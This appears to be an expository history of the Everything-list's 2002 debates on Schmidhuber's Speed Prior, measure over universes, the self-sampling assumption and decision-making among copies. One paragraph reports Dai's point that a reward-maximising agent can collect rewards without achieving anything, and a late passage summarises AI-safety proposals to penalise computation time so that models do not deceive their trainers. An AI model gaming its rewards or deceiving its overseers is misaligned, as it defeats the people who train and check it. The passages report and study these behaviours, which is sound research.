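# The Everything-list in 2002: the Speed Prior, anthropic reasoning and decisions among copies

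## The Everything-list and its discussions in 2002

The Everything-list is a public mailing list for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, founded it on 15 January 1998. In 2002 its subscribers often returned to three linked problems: how much weight to give each possible universe, whether you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers, and how to choose when copies of you face the same choice. They sometimes replied to each other within hours, and Dai once withdrew a claim less than two weeks after making it.

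In *ANNOUNCE*, Dai (1998) suggested five topics to readers of the Extropians list, a forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. What is the set of all possible universes? What probabilities should you give to being in one universe or another, before and after you look around? Why do people believe that the past and the future are both non-random, but that the future is more random than the past? Should someone who has not yet observed anything expect the universe to have many observers, perhaps infinitely many? How can anyone predict the future or "postdict" the past? Members of the Everything-list were still discussing the questions about probabilities and the number of observers in 2002.

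Dai also offered three papers as a basis for discussion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Investigations into the Doomsday Argument" dealt with a probabilistic argument that people greatly underestimate the risk of human extinction in the fairly near future. The physicist Max Tegmark's "Is 'the theory of everything' merely the ultimate ensemble theory?" proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything" (1997) argued that if our universe is computable, it may take much less information to compute all the computable universes than to compute ours alone.

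In July 2002, Schmidhuber again described a short method for running all possible programs, in a long series of messages that began with Dai's *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (2002). The method puts the programs in order. It runs one instruction of the first program at every other step, one instruction of the second at every other remaining step, and so on. The first program gets half of the computer's time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and every program eventually gets its turn. If some program produces our universe, this procedure will run it, even if nobody knows which program it is.

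Dai seems to have come across Schmidhuber's paper just before founding the list. In *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, a message in an Extropians thread, Dai (1998) thanked another member for pointing out the paper and noted that Schmidhuber and Tegmark had similar, complementary ideas but did not cite each other. The announcement of the list went out about four hours later.

### Who wrote to the list

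Dai was already known for work outside the list. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records Crypto++, a library of cryptographic code, and b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash that the bitcoin white paper later cited. Hal Finney, who knew Dai from earlier lists, questioned Dai's proposals most persistently in 2002. Schmidhuber worked at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, and defended the view that our universe is the output of a program. Russell Standish ran the high-performance computing support unit at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Bruno Marchal, a logician, was trying to derive physics from a theory of computation and consciousness. Tim May, who had a background in physics and had retired from Intel in 1986, arrived in July.

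May, Finney and Dai had all written for the cypherpunks list, whose members wanted to use cryptography to protect privacy and limit the reach of governments. Welcoming May on 7 July, Dai remarked that "two of the most prominent cypherpunks I know" were now on the Everything-list, and wondered what that meant. The list had just as much contact with the Extropians. Dai sent the June argument about self-sampling to both lists and asked for replies on the Everything-list. There were also links to academic philosophy. In his London School of Economics thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Bostrom (2000) thanked Dai, Finney and Tegmark for their input.

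### The ideas they worked with

If all possible universes exist, ours is not special in being real. A universe with slightly stronger gravity would exist too. On Tegmark's view, it would exist because its equations describe a mathematical structure, and on Schmidhuber's, because some program computes it.

Many-worlds quantum mechanics is a separate and more modest idea. It keeps a single set of physical laws, but holds that every possible result of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world. A photon fired at a half-silvered mirror goes through in one branch and bounces back in another. Writers on the list often switched between branches and universes within a paragraph, because both ideas make it hard to say in what sense one outcome is more likely than another if everything happens somewhere.

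The usual answer was measure, the weight that a universe (or an observer within one) carries when all of them exist. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, gave an example shortly before 2002. Suppose only two universes exist, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1, and their histories are identical until an experiment comes out one way in A and the other way in B. Someone offers you an even bet of $10 on A's result. If you weight the universes by measure, the bet is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8, so you should take it.

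Dai then asked why anyone had to use those weights. Finney replied that measure determines what you should expect to experience, so you are much more likely to find yourself watching A's result. Dai was not persuaded, and proposed that measure represents how much a person cares about each universe. The word "measure" therefore had two meanings on the list in 2002.

To reason about which observer you are, you need an assumption in addition to a measure over universes. Bostrom had proposed the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers there are. He developed it in his thesis and then in the book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). He started from selection effects. If your net cannot catch fish shorter than 20 cm, you can't infer from a catch of a hundred long fish whether the lake has short ones. Similarly, you can infer little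 about how often intelligent life evolves from the fact that it evolved on Earth, because nobody would be there to notice a planet where it had not.

In 1999 Dai gave the Extropians a puzzle that shows how SSA can be used to calculate a probability. You wake in a universe of twenty people. Ten of them have the numbers 0 to 9, one each, and the other ten all have the same number, a digit of pi too remote for you to calculate. You learn your own number and have to guess the digit. Bostrom (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, agreed with Dai that your best guess is your own number, and said this follows from SSA. Whatever the digit is, eleven of the twenty people have it, and only one person has each of the other numbers. So if all ten digits seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that your number is the right one rises from 10% to 55%.

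The rest of the vocabulary came from decision theory. An agent's utility function, written U, ranks outcomes numerically by how much the agent prefers them. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

If you value a holiday at 10 and a dinner at 4, a lottery ticket with a one-in-two chance of the holiday, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5, so you should prefer it to a guaranteed dinner. Utility need not correspond to money. Dai pointed out in June that under the earliest decision theories people were supposed to maximise expected money, and that later theorists dropped the restriction to money because it was unnecessary. Dai used this history to argue that other restrictions on what people may value might be unnecessary too.

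When more than one person is choosing, each person's expected utility depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Dai used in July, each player gets one year in prison if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three months and the other gets ten years. A player gets a shorter sentence by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Other games have several equilibria. When drivers choose which side of the road to use, everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is another.

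Decision theorists also disagree about which probabilities the formula should use. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of an outcome given that you perform the action, whether or not the action causes the outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would cause. The two theories usually recommend the same action, but they differ in Newcomb's problem, where you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Counting utility in dollars, an evidential reasoner expects $990,000 from taking the closed box and $11,000 from taking both. A causal reasoner answers that the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 either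 way.

Copies make this problem less artificial. A duplicate who thinks exactly as you do will almost certainly make the same choice, although your choice does not cause theirs. Dai was reading James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* that summer and recommended it to the list.

### The year 2002

The December argument about measure continued into January, now focused on the choice between two ways of weighting universes. One was the universal prior, Ray Solomonoff's assignment of probabilities to data, which favours data that short programs produce, however long the programs run. The other was the Speed Prior, which also penalises data that take long to compute. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, presented it at a conference on computational learning theory that year. On 11 January Finney (2002), in *Re: my current position*, asked Dai whether the choice between the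 two priors was not simply an empirical question.

On 17 April, in *decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) asked how many people on the list shared an interest in how decision theory bears on the all-universes hypothesis. Dai had found two relevant papers. In one, the economist Barton Lipman modelled agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. In the other, the physicist David Deutsch set out to derive the probabilities of quantum theory from the rest of the theory together with assumptions about rational choice.

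Marcus Hutter replied a week later with a theory of a decision maker for any environment that follows a computable probability distribution. The model has two computers, one for the agent and one for the environment, and the agent tries to maximise the rewards the environment sends it. Dai (2002) argued in *Re: decision theory papers* that unless the part of the environment that hands out rewards is as intelligent as the agent, the agent can find ways to collect rewards without achieving anything, much as a drug user does. Dai wanted the goals to be part of the agent and to concern the world itself rather than the signals the agent receives, since people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. Dai admitted that a general theory like this looked very difficult.

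Dai opened the thread on self-sampling on 14 June by arguing that SSA could not hold universally because it restricts what people may want for their copies. Finney and Standish objected. Dai retracted the claim on 27 June and in July posted an analysis that added game theory.

Dai started three threads on consecutive days in August. "A framework for multiverse decision theory" (11 August) set out a general scheme for choosing when you do not know which universe you are in. "Modal logic and possible worlds" (12 August) was about the logic of necessity and possibility. "SIA and the presumptuous philosopher" (13 August) discussed the self-indication assumption, the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Its title refers to a thought experiment by Bostrom. In Haggstrom's (2022) retelling, one of two candidate theories of physics implies a trillion times as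 many observers as the other.

The Speed Prior came up again on 5 September in *Schmidhuber II implies FTL communications* (Dai, 2002). Dai pointed to a paper by Ulvi Yurtsever and inferred from it that signals could travel faster than light if a short program generated quantum randomness, as Schmidhuber's theory predicts.

Much of the list's traffic that summer was about other things. May wrote at length on category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, and recommended it as a language for talking about possible worlds. He admitted that he did not know how to express Tegmark's ideas in it. Marchal wrote about provability logic, knots and learning machines. In *Re: colt*, posted on 13 August, Marchal (2002) described consciousness as the result of a machine's instinctive anticipation of its own consistency.

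### The archives

Anyone who wants to check these arguments has three copies of the list to choose from, and each has its traps.

Google Groups merges separate threads into one page, so a page's heading is a poor guide to what any given message is about. The page for "self-sampling assumption is incorrect" starts with Dai's argument of 14 June but also includes May's reading list, a history of category theory and Schmidhuber's method for computing all universes. The displayed times can also run three hours ahead of Pacific time, which can change the date. Standish's first reply on self-sampling is dated 15 June there, although it was still the evening of 14 June in California (and already the afternoon of 15 June in Sydney).

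Pages on the Mail Archive sometimes omit the author's name, so the first name a reader sees is that of the person being quoted. Dai's July message on game theory, for example, opens with "Wei Dai wrote" above a passage from June. Only the admission that follows, about having forgotten to apply game theory, shows that Dai also wrote the reply.

A third copy, on Issa Rice's site, covers 1998 to 2009 and keeps both author and date, so it is the best place to check who wrote what. The times in its headers can be wrong, though. The header of Finney's message of 11 January gives an arrival time at the archive 54 minutes earlier than the time it was sent.

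The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* is a useful index to Dai's side of the discussion, but for mailing lists it mainly covers threads that Dai started. It lists six Everything-list threads for 2002. It omits the January exchange with Finney, the July message on game theory, and the September post on faster-than-light signals, which was a reply to Standish under a new title.

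## The Speed Prior, and whether choosing a prior is a matter of fact or preference

Schmidhuber and Dai both weighted universes by way of programs. Write a universe's entire history as a string of bits, x. The universal prior gives x the probability that a general-purpose computer, fed coin flips as its program, will print something that begins with x. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^-l, so

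M(x) = Σ 2^-l(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate the sum. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a program that takes a trillion years to print x counts as much as an equally short one that takes a second. Nobody can compute M exactly, but for any prior that a computer can calculate, M gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the weight that prior gives it.

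### How the Speed Prior works

Schmidhuber objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), he imagined a "Great Programmer" who has large but limited resources, wants to run every universe, and would sensibly pick the fastest way to do it. He announced the paper to the list on 6 December 2000, in *on formally describable universes and measures*. The paper's sixth section became the 2002 conference paper.

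A procedure called FAST is faster than the method Schmidhuber described to the list in July, which gives half the computer's time to the first program, a quarter to the second, and so on. Under the July method, a 10-bit program would get less than one step in every 2^1000, because more than a thousand shorter programs come before it. FAST works in phases. In phase i, it runs each program of up to i bits for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits. In phase 12, for example, a 10-bit program gets 4 steps and a 2-bit program gets 1,024, and in phase 13 both get twice as many. FAST produces each universe as quickly as the fastest program for that universe would on its own, apart from a constant factor.

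Schmidhuber then postulated that all the data needing more than O(n) resources under this procedure (more than some constant times n) should have a total probability of 1/n. Each phase costs about twice as much as the one before, so it should get half the weight:

S(x) = Σ 2^-i × Σ 2^-l(p),

where the first sum runs over the phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the second over the programs that print x in phase i.

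Suppose two programs print the same data. One is 10 bits long and needs 2^20 steps, and the other is 15 bits long and needs 2^5. The 10-bit program first finishes in phase 30, when it gets 2^20 steps, and it finishes again in every later phase. The phase weights 2^-30, 2^-31 and so on add up to 2^-29, and multiplying by 2^-10 for the program's length gives 2^-39. The 15-bit program first finishes in phase 20, so its phase weights add up to 2^-19, and multiplying by 2^-15 for its length gives 2^-34.

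| Program | First finishes in | Weight under universal prior | Weight under Speed Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits, 2^20 steps | phase 30 | 2^-10 | 2^-39 |
| 15 bits, 2^5 steps | phase 20 | 2^-15 | 2^-34 |

The universal prior favours the short, slow program 32 to 1. The Speed Prior favours the longer, fast one by the same ratio.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, later showed that a program of l bits that takes t steps contributes about 2^-2l / t to S, so each extra bit divides its contribution by 4. Dai had noticed this within two weeks of the announcement, and argued that an extra bit should only halve the contribution and that the additional penalty was the real reason S predicts a universe without true randomness.

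The reason can be seen by comparing universes that read 100 random bits from outside with universes that generate 100 random-looking bits by a short calculation. There are 2^100 possible random strings. The universal prior gives each a weight of 2^-100, so the number of strings offsets the small weight of each, and the random universes' combined weight remains comparable to that of the others. S gives each string a weight of 2^-200, which reduces the combined weight by a factor of 2^100. Schmidhuber had answered an earlier version of the objection by saying that the other priors also give truly random universes a vanishing probability, and that S adds only the requirement that the generator be fast. But his answer dealt with the probability of each individual universe, while Dai's objection concerned their combined probability. Dai also found the conclusion itself hard to believe, since it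 would mean that the whole history of the universe could in theory be worked out from a single tea leaf.

### Zuse, the August predictions and Marchal's reply

In April 2002 Schmidhuber tried to find out who had first thought of a computable universe, and credited Konrad Zuse, who completed a working programmable computer in 1941. Zuse had proposed that the physical universe is the output of a grid of simple computers, a "Rechnender Raum" or computing space. Schmidhuber later made a web page about Zuse's thesis. In November, after a comment from the list, he revised the page to say that we already know at least one algorithm that computes our universe, "and several others".

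The August post announced the conference paper and drew three predictions from the assumption that our universe is a sample from S. The first was that the universe won't get many times older than it is now. Each new phase of FAST takes about as much computation as all the earlier phases combined, so the chance that history continues into the next phase is at most a half. If later years take no longer to compute than earlier ones, the chance that the universe lasts 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^-n, or about 0.1% for 1,024 times.

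Schmidhuber also predicted that beta decay is not random. Standard physics treats the moment when a neutron decays as unpredictable. Under S, a fast pseudorandom generator sets that moment. Such a generator is a short deterministic program whose output looks random, as the digits of π do. The decays of neutrons far apart might even be related. Schmidhuber suggested in 2000 that nobody had found such a pattern because nobody had systematically looked for one.

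The last prediction is that large-scale quantum computation "won't work well". In general, the known ways of simulating n quantum bits on an ordinary computer must track about 2^n numbers. That is about a thousand for 10 qubits and about 10^90 for 300, so a universe containing big quantum computers seems to need a very large amount of computation.

Marchal replied about a different branch of learning theory and did not address these predictions. In that branch, a machine receives the inputs and outputs of an unknown function, one pair at a time, and has to settle on a program that computes it. Any single function is trivial to learn, since a machine that always outputs the right program counts as having learned it, so the theory studies how large a class of functions one machine can learn. Hilary Putnam had shown that no machine can learn all computable functions. Case and Smith found that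 one can if it may keep changing its program forever and each program may make a finite number of mistakes, but Marchal called this result "highly theoretical".

Putnam's theorem applies to the Speed Prior because S is computable, which Schmidhuber counted as its great advantage over M. There must therefore be computable sequences that S fails to predict.

### The bank key

In January Dai had turned the quantum prediction into a choice about which computer to build. In his example, breaking a bank's encryption key would earn you $4 million, and you can build a quantum computer for $2 million or a classical one for $3 million. The classical machine is certain to work, for a profit of $1 million. If the quantum machine works with probability q, its expected profit is (4q − 2) million dollars, which is more than $1 million only if q is greater than 3/4. (If you could still build the classical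 machine after the quantum one failed, q would only need to be greater than 2/3.) So a believer in the universal prior builds the quantum computer, while a believer in the Speed Prior spends $1 million more on the classical one.

Dai then offered a second reading of the same purchase, in which both fast-to-compute and slow-to-compute universes exist, and quantum computers work only in the slow ones. Here q is the share of your concern that goes to slow universes, rather than the chance that you are in one. Someone who adopts the Speed Prior knows that the slow universes exist and "just" doesn't care about them very much.

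This idea came from the thread on the "real measure" the month before, which grew out of Dai's argument with Schmidhuber. Dai asked why anyone should care about each universe in proportion to its Speed Prior, even if a Great Programmer really were running FAST. Finney compared someone who doesn't to a gambler in a single universe who cares only about an outcome with a 10% chance and always bets on it. He said such a person might be rational in a sense, but would usually lose. Dai answered that evolution would eliminate such gamblers if there were only one universe, but that if there are many, they do very well in the universes they care about, while Finney does badly there.

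Finney's best argument was about simulations. Suppose you run two simulated worlds and label one 0.9 and the other 0.1. The labels make no difference to anyone inside, so measure has to be more than a label if people are to use it to predict what they will experience. Finney thought that running the first world nine times as often might make the difference in measure real, though he wasn't enthusiastic about the idea. Dai replied that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and that nothing obliged them to care nine times as much. It also doesn't follow that you shouldn't care about worlds you will never observe, since people who write wills care about what happens after they die.

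The disagreement was already familiar when Finney asked in January whether the choice of prior might be an empirical question. This time Finney proposed testing it by building a small quantum computer and seeing whether it worked. If it did, that would suggest that the universal prior is true, and if it didn't, that the Speed Prior is.

Dai answered that observations tell you which universes you can still affect, but do not change what you care about. If you adopt the universal prior, build the small machine and watch it fail, you can then leave the slow universes out of your decisions, because nothing you do from then on will affect them. Other versions of you who saw the machine work can leave out the fast ones. The reason to make and remember observations is to narrow down the universes you have to consider when making a choice.

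Someone who adopts the Speed Prior, on the other hand, wouldn't bother to build a quantum computer, because they care very little about the slow-to-compute universes where quantum computers work. (Dai wrote "fast-to-compute" by mistake; the argument requires "slow-to-compute".) Even after seeing someone else's quantum computer succeed, they would go on acting as if it were impossible, because they care more about the universes in which they hallucinated it.

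The bank key example supports Dai's point. A perfect test saves you $1 million whenever it shows that the quantum machine works, so if q is below 3/4, the test is worth up to q million dollars. That is $500,000 when q is 1/2 and $1 when q is one in a million. These values are the same whether q measures belief or concern, and Dai acknowledged that people who adopt the same prior will act alike on either interpretation.

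### Can an experiment choose a prior?

Finney's experiment can teach you something only if you give both priors some weight beforehand. Suppose you give 99% to the Speed Prior, S, and 1% to the universal prior, M, and that a working quantum computer has a probability of one in a million under S and 90% under M. Seeing one work would then move the odds to about 9,000 to 1 in favor of M. But M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that S gives it, so a mixture of the two is equivalent to M, up to a constant factor. An experimenter who starts with the mixture has therefore adopted the universal prior before running the experiment. Dai was right that no observation can force someone who starts with S alone to give it up.

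It doesn't follow that choosing a prior is a matter of taste, like Dai's example of preferring abstract to representational art. Someone who cares only about the fast universes could watch quantum computers break codes every day for forty years and put it all down to hallucination. Most people would call that a mistake, but Dai's account gives no grounds for calling it one. The account also doesn't answer Finney's original worry. If measure is only how much you care about each universe, it doesn't explain why you should expect tomorrow to be orderly. Dai's August framework allows the same trade-off between probability and utility, so it can't settle whether the choice is a matter of fact or preference either.

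Both of them seem to have overlooked that a small quantum computer can't test the prediction. Under the Speed Prior, a universe's weight is inversely proportional to the total number of steps needed to compute it. Suppose everything else in our universe takes 2^400 steps. A 10-qubit computer then adds almost nothing to the total, so you should expect it to work under either prior. A 450-qubit machine that takes 2^450 steps to simulate would multiply the total by about 2^50 and divide the universe's weight by the same amount. Only a machine on roughly that scale would test the prediction, which is presumably why Schmidhuber wrote "large scale".

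### Faster-than-light signals

On 2 September Standish remarked that Schmidhuber's limit on computing resources might have measurable consequences, though they would be hard to separate from the effects of the observer's own limits. Two days later Finney suggested that Schmidhuber should assume many-worlds physics, which needs no random number generator because every outcome happens. The program would then be shorter, but computing every branch would presumably take far more steps, and the Speed Prior assigns lower probability to things that take more steps to compute.

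Dai answered Standish on 5 September by citing a paper that seemed to provide a test. In *Quantum Mechanics and Algorithmic Randomness* (1999), Yurtsever argued that if quantum measurement results were compressible, meaning that a much shorter program could print them, two people could use this to send messages faster than light.

Alice and Bob are far apart and receive a stream of entangled particle pairs. As long as they measure along the same axis, they can label their results so that they both get the same string of bits. To send a 0, Bob does nothing, and Alice's block of bits has its usual hidden pattern. To send a 1, Bob turns his detector to a new direction for each particle, chosen with something like a roulette wheel. This breaks the pattern, so Alice can tell the two cases apart by whether her block is compressible. Simpler schemes fail because the proportion of ones and zeros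 is the same in both cases.

No algorithm lets Alice decide this in general, so Yurtsever has the two agree in advance on an approximation to Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually halt. If she knew enough digits of Ω, Alice could run all the short programs until every one that would ever halt had halted, then look for her block among the outputs. Some mistakes are tolerable, since a noisy channel can still carry a message. But the time needed to compute the digits of Ω grows faster than any computable function.

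In principle, Alice and Bob could communicate using a pattern that is impractical to compute. In practice, if Bob is a light year away, Alice has to decode his message within a year for it to beat a radio signal. She could do most of the work beforehand, since she can check each new block quickly once she has found the generator, but finding it is hard. Trying every 40-bit program means about a trillion attempts, which is feasible if each one is quick. But a one-megabyte seed has 2^(2^23) possible values, and Yurtsever himself thought it essentially impossible to discover such a generator by experiment.

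The Speed Prior favours short, fast generators, so Dai's argument has more force against Schmidhuber than against someone who believed in slow ones. But a generator can be fast to run and still very hard to detect, as cryptographers' generators are meant to be. Schmidhuber had allowed in 2000 that the universe's program might somehow be wired to prevent its own discovery, and had also said that the hidden patterns might be nonlocal.

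Bob's roulette wheel poses a more basic problem. Yurtsever needs it to produce incompressible directions, which it can do only if the world started out in a sufficiently complicated state. In Schmidhuber's universe, a short program computes everything, including the wheel. Anyone could in principle print Bob's directions by running that program and specifying where in its output to look. If the block is long enough, Alice's results are therefore compressible whether or not Bob scrambles them, and she reads only zeros. She would need a cruder test that can recognise the particle generator but cannot reconstruct Bob's laboratory. Faster-than-light signalling follows from Schmidhuber's theory only if such a test exists and Alice has the computing resources to run it.

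Nobody seems to have raised this at the time. Osher Doctorow replied within twenty minutes, welcoming the support for faster-than-light travel, but did not discuss the argument. Later work has been more cautious than Yurtsever about what anyone has proved. According to *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (2010), a computer can reproduce only finitely many digits of an infinite sequence of quantum results, but it was still unknown whether such a sequence is algorithmically random.

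### What became of the predictions

Schmidhuber repeated all three in a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, but allowed that quantum computers might be good at simulating quantum systems. In this version, universal quantum computers that could break codes still won't work.

Google announced in October 2025 that its Willow chip had run a calculation about 13,000 times faster than the best classical method on a leading supercomputer. This is evidence against general pessimism about quantum computing, but little evidence against the Speed Prior, because a few years of supercomputer time is tiny compared with the computation needed to produce a universe. Code-breaking would be a better test. In May 2025 Craig Gidney, also at Google, estimated that breaking a standard 2048-bit RSA key would take just under a million noisy qubits.

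A working quantum computer that could break codes would be strong evidence against a Speed Prior based on classical computers, but no evidence against one based on quantum computers. Dai had asked in December 2000 what would happen if the Great Programmer's own computer were a quantum one, since some strings would then be much faster to compute. Schmidhuber replied that the paper assumed nothing more powerful than a general Turing machine, which can change what it has already printed, and that computers which duplicate themselves forever lead to uncountable sets. His reply deals with another of Dai's examples, a computer that splits in two whenever it reads a bit, but not with a quantum computer, which can compute only what an ordinary one can, though it does some of it faster.

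The beta decay prediction has the weakest theoretical support. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant of the Speed Prior in which a program contributes 2^-l / t, so that each extra bit halves the contribution, as Dai had wanted. It still satisfies Schmidhuber's requirement that all the strings needing more than t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. But in Dai's comparison under this prior, the number of random strings, 2^100, again offsets the factor of 2^-100 on each, so random universes are not improbable as a group. Penalising slow computation therefore does not by itself imply that beta decay is pseudorandom, because the prediction also depends on penalising length twice. Schmidhuber conceded in 2000 that nobody could verify the prediction about the age of the universe.

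The Speed Prior has done better as a method of prediction. Filan and colleagues proved that if a polynomial-time program generates a sequence without randomness, both the original prior and their variant make a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. When the sequence involves chance, they could prove a good bound only for their variant, and they suspected that the original has none.

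They also showed that neither version can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, a polynomial-time program could always output the bit to which the prior assigns the lower probability. The prior should predict that sequence correctly after a few errors, but it would get every bit wrong, which is a contradiction.

Some AI safety researchers have since proposed using the Speed Prior to discourage deception in AI models. A model that pursues its own goal while pretending to share its trainers' has to keep track of both goals, and a penalty on running time might eliminate the extra computation. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* presents both this proposal and the rebuttal that fast systems required to learn many tasks tend to end up with the simplest solutions anyway, which can bring the deception back.

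## Whether copies should reason as random samples, and how they should choose

In January Dai and Finney had argued about whether a rational person may care more about some universes than others, and in June they had a similar argument about copies of one person. It started on the Extropians list, where people were discussing whether running the program of your life a second time does you any good. On 12 June Dai wrote that this is a matter of preference, and asked whether the billionth re-run would be worth as much as the first. Finney replied that the question was whether people *should* value re-runs. Dai thought this was like asking whether people should value classical music, which they either do or don't, because he saw a re-run as an end in itself.

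Finney had also asked whether it is better to have the same very pleasant experience twice, or to have it once plus a different, slightly less pleasant one. He didn't know. Dai believed the answer depends on your utility function. On 14 June he realised that this seemed to conflict with the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which treats you as a random sample from all observers.

### Four copies and a bit of pi

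In Dai's example, you agree to an experiment in which a machine makes a copy of you, A1, while the original looks on. The experimenters tell A1 what will happen next. They will make three more copies, A2, B1 and B2, and run all four on separate but identical computers. A1 and A2 will see the millionth binary digit of pi, while B1 and B2 will see the wrong digit. Each copy then has to guess the digit without knowing which copy it is. A correct guess gives A1, B1 or B2 a very pleasant experience, E1, and gives A2 a slightly less pleasant one, E2. The experimenters immediately stop any copy that guesses wrong, and stop the others when the experiment ends.

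The number a copy sees is useless as evidence, because two copies see the right number and two see the wrong one. But A1 can still choose a strategy before the copying. If every copy guesses the number it sees, A1 and A2 are right, and the result is one E1 and one E2. If every copy guesses the opposite, B1 and B2 are right, and the result is two E1s, so A1 faces Finney's choice again.

Suppose E1 is worth 10 to you and E2 is worth 8 (the numbers are only illustrations). Under SSA, you have a one-in-four chance of being each copy, so Dai calculated the expected utilities like this:

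EU(guess the number you see) = ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 8 = 4.5

EU(guess the opposite) = ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 10 = 5

Under SSA, guessing the opposite is the better choice whenever E1 is better than E2, no matter how much you want your copies to have different experiences. Dai thought a rational person could want that, so he concluded that something was wrong with SSA.

Dai's alternative was to consider yourself to be all four copies "simultaneously". Guessing the number you see is then certain to produce one E1 and one E2, and guessing the opposite is certain to produce two E1s, so you only have to decide which pair you prefer. Someone who likes variety might value the mixed pair at 18 and the identical pair at 15. On this view SSA is only an approximation, which works when the value of several experiences is close to the sum of their separate values.

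Dai (2001) had proposed the alternative more than a year earlier, in *no need for anthropic reasoning*. Dai imagined an oracle without consciousness that answers questions in order to achieve some goal. It simulates all possible worlds, finds every instance of itself that is considering the same question, and works out what would happen if they all gave the same answer. Dai suggested that people could do this too. If you have to bet on a coin, you can ask what would happen if all the instances of you, in the worlds with heads and the worlds with tails, made the same bet, instead of asking how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, pointed out that you would still need to know the measure of each kind of world.

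### Must the value of separate experiences add up?

B1 and B2 have exactly the same experience, which raises the question of whether it should count twice. To avoid this complication, Finney first gave B2 a different experience, E1′, about as good as E1. He then asked whether it can really be rational to prefer E1 and E2 to E1 and E1′ if E1′ is better than E2. Dai answered that it can, for example if E1 and E1′ are very similar.

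Standish didn't see how the value of the pair could be anything but the sum of each experience's value times its probability. He argued that variety is worth having only if you still have the first experience when you get the second, and no copy gets both.

Dai gave two answers. First, economists already accept that a second television is worth less than the first, and that owning one good can reduce the value of a similar one. Dai saw no reason why the experiences of your copies couldn't affect each other's value in the same way. Second, the example doesn't need to involve experiences. The copies could be winning prizes for the original, who would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. This avoids Standish's objection, because the original keeps both prizes.

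On 18 June Finney gave a longer argument that the values must add up. He started with a single universe, where you can have E1 for certain or a 50% chance each of E1 and E2. If you prefer E1 to E2, it seems irrational to choose the gamble. Many-worlds physics turns the gamble into two branches, one with E1 and one with E2, but nobody inside a branch can tell the difference, so the choice should stay the same. The same should hold if a machine duplicates you without splitting the rest of the universe. In each case the two experiences can't affect each other, and Finney concluded that "they can only add". Your twentieth apple is worth less than your first because by then you are sick of apples, but if there are twenty of you in twenty universes and apples are your favourite fruit, you should eat an apple in every one.

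Dai accepted this for the single universe and rejected the next step. You can't see the other branches, but you can use a theory to work out what happens in them, and that may change what you value in this one.

Dai seems to be right. Duplication always produces both E1 and E2, and a gamble between them never does, so someone who wants both experiences to happen has a reason to prefer duplication. Things that never interact can also affect each other's value. If you keep one copy of a manuscript in London and another in Sydney, the second is worth less to you than a single copy would be. Finney's apple example shows that one common cause of diminishing value, getting sick of something, doesn't apply across universes, but it doesn't rule out other causes. His conclusion is more convincing for someone who cares only about how good each copy's experience is for that copy.

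Dai had argued that evolution would favour people who want their copies to have varied experiences, because such copies would have more knowledge and skills between them and would outcompete copies who had all done the same things. After Finney's reply, Dai gave up this argument, agreeing that it works only for copies in the same universe. In a postscript to the same message, on 27 June, Dai also retracted the claim that SSA was incorrect and promised to explain later.

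### The television and the stereo

On 15 July, Dai (2002) explained in *SSA and game theory* that the June argument had left out game theory, which applies whenever several people make decisions that affect each other, even if they are copies with the same preferences.

Dai replaced the four copies with two, A and B, who choose prizes for the original. Each has to choose option 1 or 2 without knowing whether it is A or B. Option 1 gets the original a good television if A chooses it and a stereo if B does. Option 2 gets the original a worse television if A chooses it and a good television if B does. The original likes the good television best and the stereo least as single prizes, but would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions.

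The June method leads to option 2. You are equally likely to be A or B, so option 1 gives you equal chances of winning a good television or a stereo, while option 2 gives you equal chances of winning a worse television or a good one. Even the worse television is better than the stereo. But if both copies reason this way, the original ends up with two televisions.

In July Dai instead assigned a utility to the whole set of prizes, and asked what you should do if you expect the other copy to make a particular choice. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the good television and the stereo together are worth 10, two good televisions 8, a worse and a good television 7, and the worse television and the stereo 5. If you expect the other copy to choose 1, choosing 1 gives a set worth 10. Choosing 2 gives a set worth 5 if you are A and 8 if you are B, an average of 6.5. The table shows all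 four cases.

| Your choice | Other copy chooses 1 | Other copy chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Option 2 | 6.5 | 7 |

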